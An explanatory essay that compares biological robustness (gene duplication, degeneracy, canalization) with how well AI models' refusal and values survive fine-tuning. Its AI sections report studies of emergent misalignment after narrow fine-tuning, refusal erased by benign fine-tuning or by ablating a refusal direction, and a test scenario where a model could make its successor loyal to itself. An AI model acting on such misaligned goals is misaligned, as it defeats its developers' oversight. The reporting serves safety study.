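# Redundancy, Degeneracy and Canalization: Biological Routes to Robustness and the Encoding of AI Values

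## What it means for a trait to be robust, in organisms and in trained models

A trait is robust if it persists when something disturbs the system that produces it. Organisms constantly face copying errors in DNA, heat, poor food and random fluctuations in the chemistry of each cell, yet most still grow into functioning members of their species. Robustness is also a question for large language models, the systems behind AI assistants. Developers train these models to behave in certain ways, but that behaviour does not always survive when other people train the models further for their own purposes.

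Biologists attribute the robustness of organisms to many features of their genetic networks, and three matter most for the comparison with AI. Redundancy means that identical or near-identical parts perform the same function, as when a genome carries a spare copy of a gene. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same result despite genetic or environmental disturbance, though papers differ in how they use the term. For example, *Determinative Developmental Cell Lineages Are Robust to Cell Deaths* uses it as a synonym for robustness in general, while *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories* ties it to development, which is the more useful sense for distinguishing the three routes.

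### Measuring robustness

An organism's genotype is its full hereditary information. Its phenotype is its observable characteristics, including form, chemistry, growth and behaviour. Mutations change the genotype, but many have no visible effect because many different genotypes produce the same phenotype. Mutational robustness is the degree to which a trait stays the same when the genes behind it change.

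To put a number on it, one takes a defined set of perturbations (changes to a system's parts or inputs), applies each separately, and counts the share that leaves the trait intact. For short molecules the count can be complete. The formula for single-letter mutations in *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* amounts to

ρ = n / ((K − 1) × L)

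where L is the length of the sequence, K the number of letters in its alphabet, and n the number of one-letter variants that keep the original phenotype. An RNA molecule twelve letters long, written in four letters, has 36 such variants. If 27 of them fold into the same shape, its robustness is 0.75. The same kind of count works for disturbances other than mutations. In the computer model of developing tissue in *Neutrality and Robustness in Evo-Devo*, researchers flipped the state of every gene in every cell, one at a time, and recorded how often the tissue returned to its stable pattern of gene activity.

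The score depends heavily on which trait is measured, even when the kind of damage is the same. Yeast is the best-studied case, because a consortium of laboratories deleted nearly every yeast gene, one at a time. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that cells survived the loss of any one of about 5,000 genes but died without any one of about 1,000 others, so survival has a robustness of roughly 83 percent against single deletions. If the trait is normal growth under standard laboratory conditions, the figure falls to about 40 percent. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* reviews a screen by Hillenmeyer and colleagues, who grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions and concluded that 97 percent of the genes were necessary for optimal growth in at least one of them. If the trait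 is optimal growth in every condition tested, robustness is therefore about 3 percent.

Robustness to even a single chemical can involve separate traits. Plech, Tomala and colleagues (2017), in *Power provides protection*, exposed 15 yeast strains to rising doses of a mutagen that caused similar numbers of mutations in all of them. The strains differed in how many cells died immediately and in how well the survivors grew, but the two differences were uncorrelated (r = 0.028, though 15 strains is a small sample). Besides causing mutations, the chemical poisons cells by binding to proteins in the cell membrane. Immediate deaths correlated with the activity of genes for those proteins, so the death rate mostly measured tolerance to the poison rather than to mutations. Growth despite mutations correlated with the cell's capacity to generate energy.

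How robust a trait is depends on the class of perturbation. The simulated embryos in *Phenotypes to remember* recovered very well from disturbed starting states, moderately well from random changes to the strengths of the interactions between genes, and rather poorly from the removal of interactions. In the bacterium *E. coli*, strains that coped better with environmental stress tended to cope worse with mutations, although the correlation in *Effect of random and hub gene disruptions on environmental and mutational robustness* reached statistical significance only without one extreme strain. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* reports the opposite pattern, in which genes that protect against one class of perturbation give similar protection against the others. Because robustness to one class may or may not extend to another,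 each has to be tested.

A trait can also be robust without being good. *Robustness quantification of a mutant library screen revealed key genetic markers* separates robustness from fitness. A strain that grows equally slowly in every environment is robust, and so is a harmful habit in a trained model that survives every attempt to train it away.

### How developers build a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of arithmetic operations that use them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with its own weights. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity, and they differ from one text to the next. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it to the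 text and runs the model again. The weights change only during training, through many small adjustments that make the desired output more probable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a set of models and documented their full training history in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each model has 6.9 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, it learned to predict the next token across 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens, which included longer and higher-quality documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant, first with 2.15 million example conversations and then with 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than one percent of what the model had already processed.

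Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data and is not intended to change the model's values. The usual example is a company that trains a model on mathematics problems to make the model better at mathematics.

### Matching the two vocabularies

| In an organism | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
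|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Genes are strings of discrete letters; weights vary by degrees |
| Phenotype | Behaviour | Behaviour depends on the prompt, much as a phenotype depends on the environment |
| Mutation | Fine-tuning, or damage to the weights | Fine-tuning moves many weights at once, towards a goal |
| Development | Training, or a single run of the model | The two choices give the weights different roles |

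These correspondences are inferences from comparing the two fields, and most of the machine-learning researchers whose experiments bear on them do not draw the comparison. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is an exception. It studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as if they were families of organisms. Related models resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would not be expected to produce this pattern, which suggests that developers keep changing their models in the same directions. The study treated the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence and languages, as its DNA, so the finding concerns labels more than weights or behaviour. Even so, it suggests that the share of random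 changes a trait survives may be a poor guide to whether it will survive a change that somebody chose or that many developers repeat.

The row for development is awkward because development has two possible counterparts in a model. In an organism, development is the process by which a genotype, in some environment, becomes a body. One counterpart is a single run of the model, which turns weights and a prompt into behaviour. The other is training, a long process with early and late stages, during which structure forms that no engineer specified. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process, in which patterns in the data shape a model's internal structures and those structures determine its behaviour. Training is the better match for canalization, which is the tendency of a building process to reach the same end despite disturbances along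 the way. But then the weights correspond to the finished body, and the data and training recipe correspond to the genotype.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing the answers in essentially different ways, and then diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Two models that behave alike today may therefore differ in how well that behaviour withstands retraining, and testing only their present behaviour would not reveal the difference.

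### Refusing requests and holding values

A model's safety is at least two traits, though people often speak of it as one. The narrower trait is refusal, which means declining a request for something harmful. The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with, usually as judged by another language model. That rate describes the trait, and the change in it after a perturbation indicates how robust the trait is.

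Values, in the working sense that experiments can test, are tendencies that guide a model's choices across many situations, most of which involve no harmful request. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), lists fifteen, including expressing uncertainty, remaining open to redirection and protecting human agency. Tice and colleagues tested for values with 4,174 scenarios that each offer an aligned choice, roughly one that developers and users would want, and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own.

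Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning affects refusal and values differently. Refusal is fragile even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), such data typically raised the attack success rate sharply, sometimes to its ceiling after as few as 100 examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training two models on school mathematics problems weakened refusal substantially, though less than harmful data did. By contrast, when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rate of misaligned choices generally stayed at its post-training level. These studies used different models and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive. Values were also vulnerable to some kinds of fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained the models on a narrow set of bad medical, financial or sporting advice,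 all of them became broadly misaligned, including those whose pretraining had featured well-behaved AI.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a second reason to treat the traits separately, based on a model's internal activity. Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-3, whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout its training. The pattern of activity that distinguishes moral from neutral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated it once, after which it stayed stable. The refusal direction, a pattern whose presence causes the model to decline a request, was largely new in post-training. Its similarity to the nearest pretraining precursor was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Ablating the refusal direction (switching it off) reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero but shifted the model's score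 for moral judgement by only 0.02. The defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) relies on a similar distinction between recognising harm and acting on that recognition.

The experiment separates refusal from moral knowledge, but moral knowledge is only part of what values would require, because judging that an act is wrong is different from choosing against it. The closest causal test of what refusal depends on used only OLMo-3, and in a Llama model refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

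*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examined a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful queries. It gave some bad answers in a few narrow areas, 7 percent by the paper's measure, but showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice then made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version with refusal training. In this setting, a model could lack refusal without having bad values, and refusal training did little to protect a model's values. Safety training did give some protection in another OpenAI model, o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, a version trained without safety data became more misaligned than the ordinary one.

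Even "values" may be too coarse a label. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of narrowly harmful material. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully also described themselves as harmful, while others still identified as aligned. A model's behavior and its self-description can therefore imply different values.

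### Why it matters after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy them and train the copies. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents these models as a tree, with a pretrained model at the root and each later model starting from its parent's weights. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct derivatives had derivatives of their own, so most of the family descends from those two fine-tuned models. A trait lost in either one would probably be missing from all its descendants unless someone trained the trait back in.

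Much of this retraining is not meant to change values. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) observes that organisations routinely fine-tune models for specialised tasks without realising that this may compromise safety. Its results are somewhat reassuring, since only 2 of the 12 open models it tested became broadly misaligned with any consistency after narrow harmful training. But ordinary training data can also shift values. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained models on WildChat and Alpaca, two datasets normally used to improve instruction-following, and found that the resulting models expressed different values, with the WildChat models more often neutral. Later preference training changed these values little. Developers who want a trait to survive such retraining usually don't control it, so they have to build in any protection before releasing the weights.

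## Gene duplication as protection against mutation

The simplest protection an organism can have against a future mutation is a second copy of a gene. Most genes hold the instructions for a protein, and a cell with two working copies makes the protein from both. If a mutation ruins one copy, the cell can keep making the protein from the other, and the organism may show no sign of damage. Extra copies arise by accident. Levasseur and Pontarotti (2011), in *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes*, distinguish duplications of a stretch of DNA, which happen frequently in plants, animals and fungi, from duplications of the whole genome, which are much rarer.

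The surviving copy need not become more active. Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues (2017), in *Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness*, studied 56 pairs of duplicated yeast proteins. They deleted one member of each pair and recorded which other proteins the remaining member bound. In 22 pairs, the remaining protein took over some of the lost protein's partners, usually with no significant increase in its abundance. Further tests on five of these pairs suggested that the two proteins had been competing for the same partners, so removing one left more partners free for the other.

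### The arithmetic of spare copies

Suppose that each copy of a gene fails with probability p, that the failures are independent, and that one working copy is enough. Two copies both fail with probability p × p, and every further copy multiplies the result by p again. For n copies,

P(all n copies fail) = pⁿ

and the function survives with probability 1 − pⁿ. Spare copies therefore help most when failures are rare. If one copy fails once in a thousand cases, two fail together once in a million. If one copy fails 74 percent of the time, two still fail together 55 percent of the time, and it takes eight copies to bring the figure below 10 percent.

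The protection that duplicate genes provide depends on the copies failing independently. If a single event can disable all of them, adding more helps little, and the same would be true of several safeguards inside one AI model.

### Testing Ohno's hypothesis

In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that duplication also helps evolution produce new functions. While one copy performs the original function, the other can accumulate mutations that natural selection would normally remove, and occasionally these give it a new function. But mutations that destroy a gene's function are far more common than mutations that create a new one, so the spare copy will probably lose its function before it gains another. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

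Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, tested the idea with a gene for a fluorescent protein from a marine relative of the jellyfish. They inserted it into the bacterium *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Some plasmids carried two working copies of the gene. The control plasmids carried one working copy and one disabled copy, which kept them the same size as the others. The researchers placed the two copies in opposite directions to stop the bacteria from losing or multiplying them, and gave each copy a switch controlled by a different chemical.

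Each round, or "generation", began with mutagenesis, which changed about two of the protein's amino acids per gene copy. The researchers then moved the mutated genes into fresh plasmids and bacteria. A sorting machine kept the brightest 60 percent of cells in the first generation, the brightest 1 percent in the second and the brightest 0.01 percent after that. The researchers ran 36 experiments of five generations each, under six selection rules. The results below come from the populations selected for green light.

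In the first generation, before any sorting, mutagenesis destroyed fluorescence in 73.7 percent of the single-copy variants and 59 percent of the double-copy variants. The formula predicts 0.74², or about 55 percent, for the double-copy variants. A slight tendency for the two copies to fail together could explain the excess, but so could measurement error, since there were only three replicates. In the second generation, 18.4 percent of the single-copy variants and 36 percent of the double-copy variants still glowed after mutagenesis.

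From the third generation on, the difference disappeared. To find out why, the researchers took about 300 variants from each generation and switched on one copy at a time. In the double-copy populations, 38 percent of cells contained a dead copy after the first generation, and 81 percent did after the fourth. The sorting machine had selected cells for brightness, and a cell with one good copy could be bright enough to be kept. Having two copies did help at first, since the double-copy plasmid started out about 1.5 times as bright as the control, but single mutations that brightened one copy gave a larger advantage.

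Robustness kept rising in both kinds of population after that, for a reason unrelated to duplication. A mutation that helps the protein fold properly spread through all the populations, which probably made each copy harder to break.

The results gave less support to Ohno's hypothesis about new functions. The double-copy populations accumulated more mutations early on than the single-copy populations (0.83 per gene in the first generation, against 0.46), and some useful combinations of mutations became common about a generation sooner. Yet they did not evolve green fluorescence any faster relative to their starting brightness. The experiment tested one gene under a very high mutation rate and harsh selection, and single mutations were enough to shift its colour. Mihajlovic and colleagues note that a spare copy might help more with a trait that needs several mutations at once.

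### Why exact copies rarely last

Population genetics had predicted this kind of decay long before the experiment. Krakauer and Nowak (1999) review the models in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*. In these models, A and B are the working copies of a gene, and a and b are the broken versions. If one working copy is enough, organisms with AB, Ab or aB do equally well, and only those with ab die. Natural selection therefore does almost nothing to remove the first broken copy. A parent with two working copies has slightly fewer ab offspring, but this advantage is only about as large as the rate at which mutation breaks the copies. If A and B mutate equally often, chance eventually silences one of them; otherwise, selection eliminates the one that mutates more.

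A duplicate gene can escape silencing by diverging from the original. Sometimes it gains a new function. In other cases, each copy loses a different part of the original function, so the organism needs both. Either kind of divergence preserves the duplicate but removes some or all of the backup, because the two copies can no longer fully replace each other.

In 1997, Nowak and colleagues worked out several conditions under which redundancy can persist. The simplest is that the organism benefits from more of the product, as with the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Selection then favours every working copy for its output, and the backup is a side effect. Two copies that do the same job can also persist if the less effective one mutates less often, which offsets its weaker performance.

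A copy can also survive because selection maintains it for a separate function. Suppose B has such a function and can also perform A's, though less well. B remains a backup as long as mutations destroy its ability to perform A's function less often than they disable A.

The last condition involves errors that are not inherited. Even an intact gene can fail to do its work in a particular individual because something goes wrong during development. Let δ be the probability of such a failure and u the rate at which mutation destroys a copy. An nth copy makes a difference only in individuals in which the other n − 1 have all failed, which happens with probability δⁿ⁻¹. Selection can preserve the copy if this benefit exceeds the rate of loss:

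δⁿ⁻¹ > u, or equivalently n < 1 + ln u / ln δ

If development fails once in a hundred cases and mutation occurs once in a million, for example, n must be less than 4, so selection can maintain up to three copies. Because the chances of failure multiply, each extra copy makes total failure less likely, but it also weakens selection for keeping further copies. A fourth would be needed so rarely that mutation would destroy it before selection could preserve it.

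### Gene deletions in yeast

Yeast was the first organism in which biologists could measure how much protection duplicate genes still give across nearly the whole genome, thanks to the collection of single-gene deletions. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues published the best-known analysis in 2003 (reproduced in Gu 2023, *Evolution of Genetic Robustness*). They compared 1,147 genes that had a duplicate with 1,275 singletons, genes without one, on five growth media. Deletion was lethal for 29.0 percent of the singletons and 12.4 percent of the duplicates. It had a weak effect or none for 39.5 percent of the singletons and 64.3 percent of the duplicates.

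The gap of 24.8 percentage points is a rough estimate of the share of duplicates that are dispensable because the other copy compensates. That share is about 284 genes, or 23 percent of the roughly 1,240 genes in the sample whose deletion did little or no harm, which is close to the 2003 study's minimum of a quarter. Most harmless deletions therefore need another explanation. Unrelated genes may compensate for the loss, or the deleted gene may matter only under conditions that nobody tested.

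Two further patterns fit the idea of backup. Deletions were less often harmless when the sequences of the two duplicates had diverged more (r = −0.95). In 72 of the 98 pairs where deleting one gene had a different effect from deleting the other, losing the more active gene did more harm.

Single deletions still leave serious doubt about whether duplicates are dispensable because they back each other up or because unimportant genes are more likely to duplicate. The second explanation is a real possibility in yeast. Hsiao and Vitkup (2008) note in *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* that earlier work had found that important yeast genes duplicate less readily. Deleting both members of a pair avoids this problem, because if each gene backs up the other, losing both should do more harm than the two separate losses would suggest.

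Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, examined double deletions for 494 pairs of duplicate genes. They found this extra harm in 39.5 percent of the pairs that came from an ancient duplication of the whole yeast genome and in 18.4 percent of those from smaller duplications. The figure was 6.6 percent among duplicates paired at random, so a general property of genes that duplicate cannot explain all of the backup between true pairs.

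Their data also show the decay that theory predicts. Of the 228 pairs from smaller duplications, 186 had no detectable backup, and most of those were very old. Among ten younger pairs that still had some backup, it weakened steadily with age. But a number of ancient pairs kept strong backup, which Li and colleagues attribute to natural selection. These pairs tended to belong to the same protein complexes and share binding partners.

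### The dispute over mice and humans

In 2007, separate analyses of mouse knockouts by Liang and Li and by Liao and Zhang found no sign of the yeast pattern. Su, Wang and Gu (2014), in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness*, confirmed the result with newer data. They found that 44.8 percent of singletons and 46.3 percent of duplicates were essential, meaning that loss of the gene kills the mouse or makes it infertile. Liao and Zhang concluded that duplicates give mice almost no protection. Liang and Li thought the protection was real but hidden because the genes that had duplicated in mice were more important to begin with.

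Su and colleagues blamed the sample. Laboratories choose which genes to knock out, and they prefer genes whose loss will probably have a visible effect. Genes that duplicated within the last 100 million years made up 19.6 percent of the duplicates that they dated across the mouse genome but only 1.4 percent of those in the knockout data. These young duplicates are the ones that should still be able to replace each other. The paper expresses the idea in a simple model:

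P(essential) = (1 − g)(1 − e^(−λt))

Here t is the time since duplication, λ is the rate at which duplicates lose the ability to compensate, and g is the probability that other parts of the genetic network cover the loss. A new duplicate has t = 0 and is never essential. As t grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the gene behaves like a singleton.

About 23 percent of mouse genes that duplicated after the main groups of mammals separated were essential, compared with 54 percent of those that duplicated more than 700 million years ago. The figure for the youngest group is uncertain because it rests on only about 32 genes, or 1.4 percent of the 2,260 duplicates that Su and colleagues dated in the knockout data. Correcting for the missing young duplicates lowered the estimate for all duplicates to 41.7 percent, but this was not significantly below the 44.8 percent for singletons, so the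 argument about the genome as a whole remained unsettled. Age seems to matter, but the average mouse duplicate may be little safer to lose than a singleton. Su and colleagues concede that this may partly be because important old genes cancel out the protection among young ones, as Liang and Li proposed.

For humans, the early evidence came from lists of disease genes. Hsiao and Vitkup found that genes with a duplicate at least 90 percent identical in sequence were about a third as likely to carry known disease mutations as genes with only distant relatives. This evidence is indirect, and the lists were incomplete and weighted towards single-gene disorders.

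Researchers can now run the same kind of test in human cells as in yeast. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, knocked out the genes in 678 duplicate pairs, singly and together, in a colon cancer cell line and a line of fairly normal blood cells. They found compensation in 42 pairs (6.2 percent), only 12 of which showed it in both lines. Across five such datasets, the median cell line had compensation in 3.6 percent of duplicate pairs, compared with an estimated 1.7 percent of random gene pairs.

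That is about twice the background rate. In yeast, the rate was nearly three times the background for pairs from smaller duplications and nearly six times for pairs from the whole-genome duplication. The comparison may somewhat understate compensation in humans, because many human genes belong to large families and a third relative can cover for the two that the researchers removed. Compensation also varies by cell type, and the share rose to between 10 and 14 percent when the researchers counted every pair that showed it in at least one of ten cell lines.

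Shen and colleagues found that about 2 percent of pairs compensated in a wide range of cell lines. The share was similar for ancient and young duplicates, whereas the mouse model predicts a simple decline with age. Their explanation is that many young duplicates are incomplete copies that could never replace the original, while some ancient pairs persist because the organism needs their combined output or because each gene has other functions that preserve it. Both reasons are among the conditions under which Nowak and colleagues expected redundancy to last.

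### Duplicates that need each other

A duplicate can also make a cell more fragile. In the experiment by Diss and colleagues, one protein compensated for the loss of the other in 22 of the 56 yeast pairs, but in 19 others, deleting one protein caused the remaining one to lose binding partners. In most of these 19 pairs, only one protein depended on the other.

Some duplicated proteins probably depend on their partners because the original protein bound to other molecules of its own kind. After the gene for such a protein duplicates, the two versions can bind to each other, and over time one may come to need the other for stability. Dependent pairs were more likely than other pairs to bind each other, and the dependent protein often became scarcer when its partner was gone.

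Such a pair is more likely to fail than a single gene. If a function needs both proteins, it fails whenever either one fails, with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.1, a single gene fails 10 percent of the time, a redundant pair 1 percent and a fully dependent pair 19 percent. Growth data from a larger set of yeast genes fit this pattern for duplicates from small-scale events. When the two proteins bound each other, losing one slowed growth more than losing a singleton did. But duplicates from the whole-genome event were slightly safer to lose than singletons, even when they bound each other.

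Dandage and Landry (2019), in *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, used gene knockouts in more than 450 human cell lines and found that losing a duplicate tended to be more harmful if its protein bound its partner's protein. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks*, looked at 930 tumour samples, in which cells had often lost one of a gene's two chromosomal copies. They tested 5,128 links between the loss of a gene and the amount of protein made from its duplicate. That amount rose in 12 percent of cases and fell in 10 percent. These are correlations in tumours with many other mutations, but the near balance resembles the one in yeast. Knowing that a gene has a duplicate is therefore not enough to predict whether the duplicate will help.

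### Sir2 and Hst1

One duplicate gene can also back up the other long after the two have taken on different functions. The yeast proteins Sir2 and Hst1 descend from one gene that duplicated about 100 million years ago, and their sequences are still 63 percent identical. Both help switch genes off by removing chemical tags from histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. But Sir2 silences long stretches of chromosome, while Hst1 is part of the Sum1 complex, a group of proteins that switches off specific genes yeast needs only when it forms spores.

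Hickman and Rusche (2007), in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*, investigated why these spore genes stayed mostly switched off in yeast without Hst1. Deleting Sir2 alone had no effect on the genes, deleting Hst1 alone raised their activity modestly, and deleting both raised it far more. Sir2 was evidently substituting for Hst1, but only when Hst1 was missing. They confirmed this by locating the proteins in the cell. In yeast without Hst1, Sir2 attached to the Sum1 complex, though more weakly than Hst1 normally does. They found no such attachment in ordinary yeast.

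They also made a version of Hst1 that could join the complex but could not remove the tags. The spore genes became more active than they did when Hst1 was absent, because the inactive protein kept Sir2 out of the complex. Whether a backup works can therefore depend on how the original fails. Deletion experiments remove a gene completely, so they may overstate the protection against mutations that leave a broken protein in place.

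A related yeast species that split off before the duplication has one gene instead of the two. When Hickman and Rusche put that gene into ordinary yeast, it could make up for the loss of Hst1, and its protein could also bind to one of Sir2's usual partners. The original gene probably did both jobs, and Sir2 has kept a weak affinity for the Sum1 complex. Selection preserves Sir2 for its own role, and its ability to stand in for Hst1 persists as a by-product. Because the two proteins normally have different roles but one can fill in for the other, they are closer to degeneracy than to redundancy.

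## Degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job

When deleting a yeast gene does no harm and the gene has no duplicate, unrelated parts of the cell may be doing its job. In a 2001 review, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples of this from every level of biology, from molecules to whole populations, and called the property degeneracy. Molecular biologists already used the word, which doesn't imply decline here, for the genetic code, in which different sequences can encode the same amino acid.

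Edelman and Gally distinguished redundant parts, which are identical, from degenerate parts, which are built differently but can do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system, gives a twin-engine boat as an example of redundancy and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy.

In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) make a second requirement explicit. Several parts must be able to perform the same function, and each part must be able to perform more than one. Two pumps of different design that can only drain the same cellar would meet the first requirement but not the second. Other researchers are less strict, and some use "redundancy" and "degeneracy" interchangeably.

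### From the genetic code to the immune system

The genetic code is the standard molecular example. A cell reads a gene in three-letter units called codons. Of the 64 codons, three mark the end of the protein, and the other 61 each specify one of 20 amino acids, the protein's building blocks, so most amino acids have more than one codon. CUU and CUC both specify leucine, for instance, so a mutation that turns one into the other leaves the protein's sequence unchanged.

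The two codons are still not exact equivalents, because the cell reads different codons with different carrier molecules, whose supplies vary. In 2013 Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel found that genes using different codons for the same amino acid produce protein at similar rates in well-fed *E. coli*, but at very different rates when the cell runs short of that amino acid.

Whole chemical pathways can overlap in the same way. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, two routes by which cells break down glucose. Each can substitute for the other, but their total effects differ. For instance, the pentose phosphate pathway also supplies material for building DNA.

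Edelman first studied degeneracy in the immune system. The body produces a huge variety of immune cells, each with its own form of receptor. A foreign molecule fits many of these receptors, some more tightly than others, and each receptor can bind several foreign molecules. If the cells with the best-fitting receptor are missing, others can still respond to the same infection. Each of these other cells also binds molecules that the missing cells would not have bound, so they are not spare copies.

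Crustaceans move food through part of the stomach with a regular nerve signal, the pyloric rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on degeneracy in neuroscience, describes work by Eve Marder in which two simulated circuits produced the same rhythm even though their ion channels and the connections between their cells had completely different properties. Recordings confirmed that real animals also produce the same rhythm with different circuits. This is good evidence that many structures can produce one output, but it doesn't show that an animal has another circuit to fall back on if the first fails.

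### Measuring the two properties

In 1999 Edelman and the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns proposed a numerical measure for each property. Their method feeds random noise into parts of a system and calculates how much of it shows up in the output.

The calculation starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits.

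Let X be a system of n parts, O its output and A any group of its parts. An experimenter disturbs the parts in A with independent random noise. The mutual information between A and the output is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

where H(A, O) is the uncertainty about A and O taken together. The result is zero if A has no effect on the output, and it grows as the output reveals more about what happened to A.

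Now let Mₖ be the average mutual information over all possible groups of k parts. M₁ is the average for single parts, and Mₙ is the value for the whole system. Redundancy R and degeneracy D are then

R = n × M₁ − Mₙ

D = Σₖ [Mₖ − (k/n) × Mₙ], with k running from 1 to n

R adds the information that the parts convey singly and subtracts what they convey together, so it counts duplicated information. D compares the information each group of parts conveys with the group's proportional share of the total. If a third of the parts always conveyed a third of the information, D would be zero. It rises when small groups convey more than their share.

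A simple example has three switches connected to some lamps. Three is the smallest informative number because D is always half of R when there are only two parts. Flipping a switch toggles each lamp it controls. The noise flips only the switches in the chosen group, each with probability one half.

If the switches are exact copies, all three control the same lamp. If they are separate parts, each controls its own lamp. If they partly overlap, each controls two of three lamps: the first controls A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A.

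| Wiring | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | Redundancy R | Degeneracy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Separate parts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping parts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the overlapping case, one randomly flipped switch produces two equally likely lamp patterns, or 1 bit, and two switches produce four patterns, or 2 bits. The third switch adds no new pattern, because flipping it has the same effect as flipping both of the others. R is therefore 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, and D is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1. The user can lose any one switch and still produce every pattern. With copies, the user can lose two switches and still control the same lamp, but the copies control only that one. With separate switches, the user loses control of a lamp with each switch lost.

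Copies and overlapping parts have the same degeneracy score here, so telling them apart in a system this small also requires the redundancy score. The difference is clearer in larger systems. Seven switches on one lamp give R = 6 and D = 3. If the seven switches instead control three lamps, with each switch changing a different combination, R falls to 4 and D rises to 5.8. Tononi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated neural networks. Degeneracy was low when the parts all affected the output independently or all affected it in the same way, and high when they had both shared and independent effects.

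The measures have serious practical limits. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) applied the degeneracy score to simulated gene networks with ten nodes, each either on or off. Cutting connections raised the score, although damage ought to reduce a network's ability to compensate. Some nodes had become isolated and stopped changing, and the score can't be used to tell a robust output from one that stays steady because nothing reaches it. Once every node flipped occasionally at random, cutting connections lowered the score as expected. Some networks also had negative scores, which have no clear biological meaning.

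Size is a harder problem, because a network of 100 on-off nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and a reliable estimate would need a simulation that visits each of them at least once. An exact score for a language model with billions of weights is therefore infeasible. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, add that the redundancy score is a single number that does not identify which parts are redundant. They propose counting the connections in a wiring diagram that could be removed because another route has the same kind of influence. This method works for networks with thousands of nodes, but it does not measure what a network does with its wiring.

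### How spare capacity travels along a chain

Sir2 directly takes the place of Hst1. Whitacre and Bender argue that degenerate parts in a large collection can also help each other indirectly, which they call networked buffering.

Suppose a workshop has three tasks, X, Y and Z. Some workers can do X or Y and the rest can do Y or Z, but each does only one task at a time. One day there is less X to do and more Z. A worker no longer needed at X can move to Y, which frees someone there who can do Z to switch to it. Spare capacity at X has then relieved the shortage at Z, even though no worker can do both tasks.

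Nobody has to plan these moves. Workers only have to take up unfinished work they can do, and the moves have to happen faster than the demands change. There also has to be spare capacity somewhere, because the chain can pass it along but can't create it.

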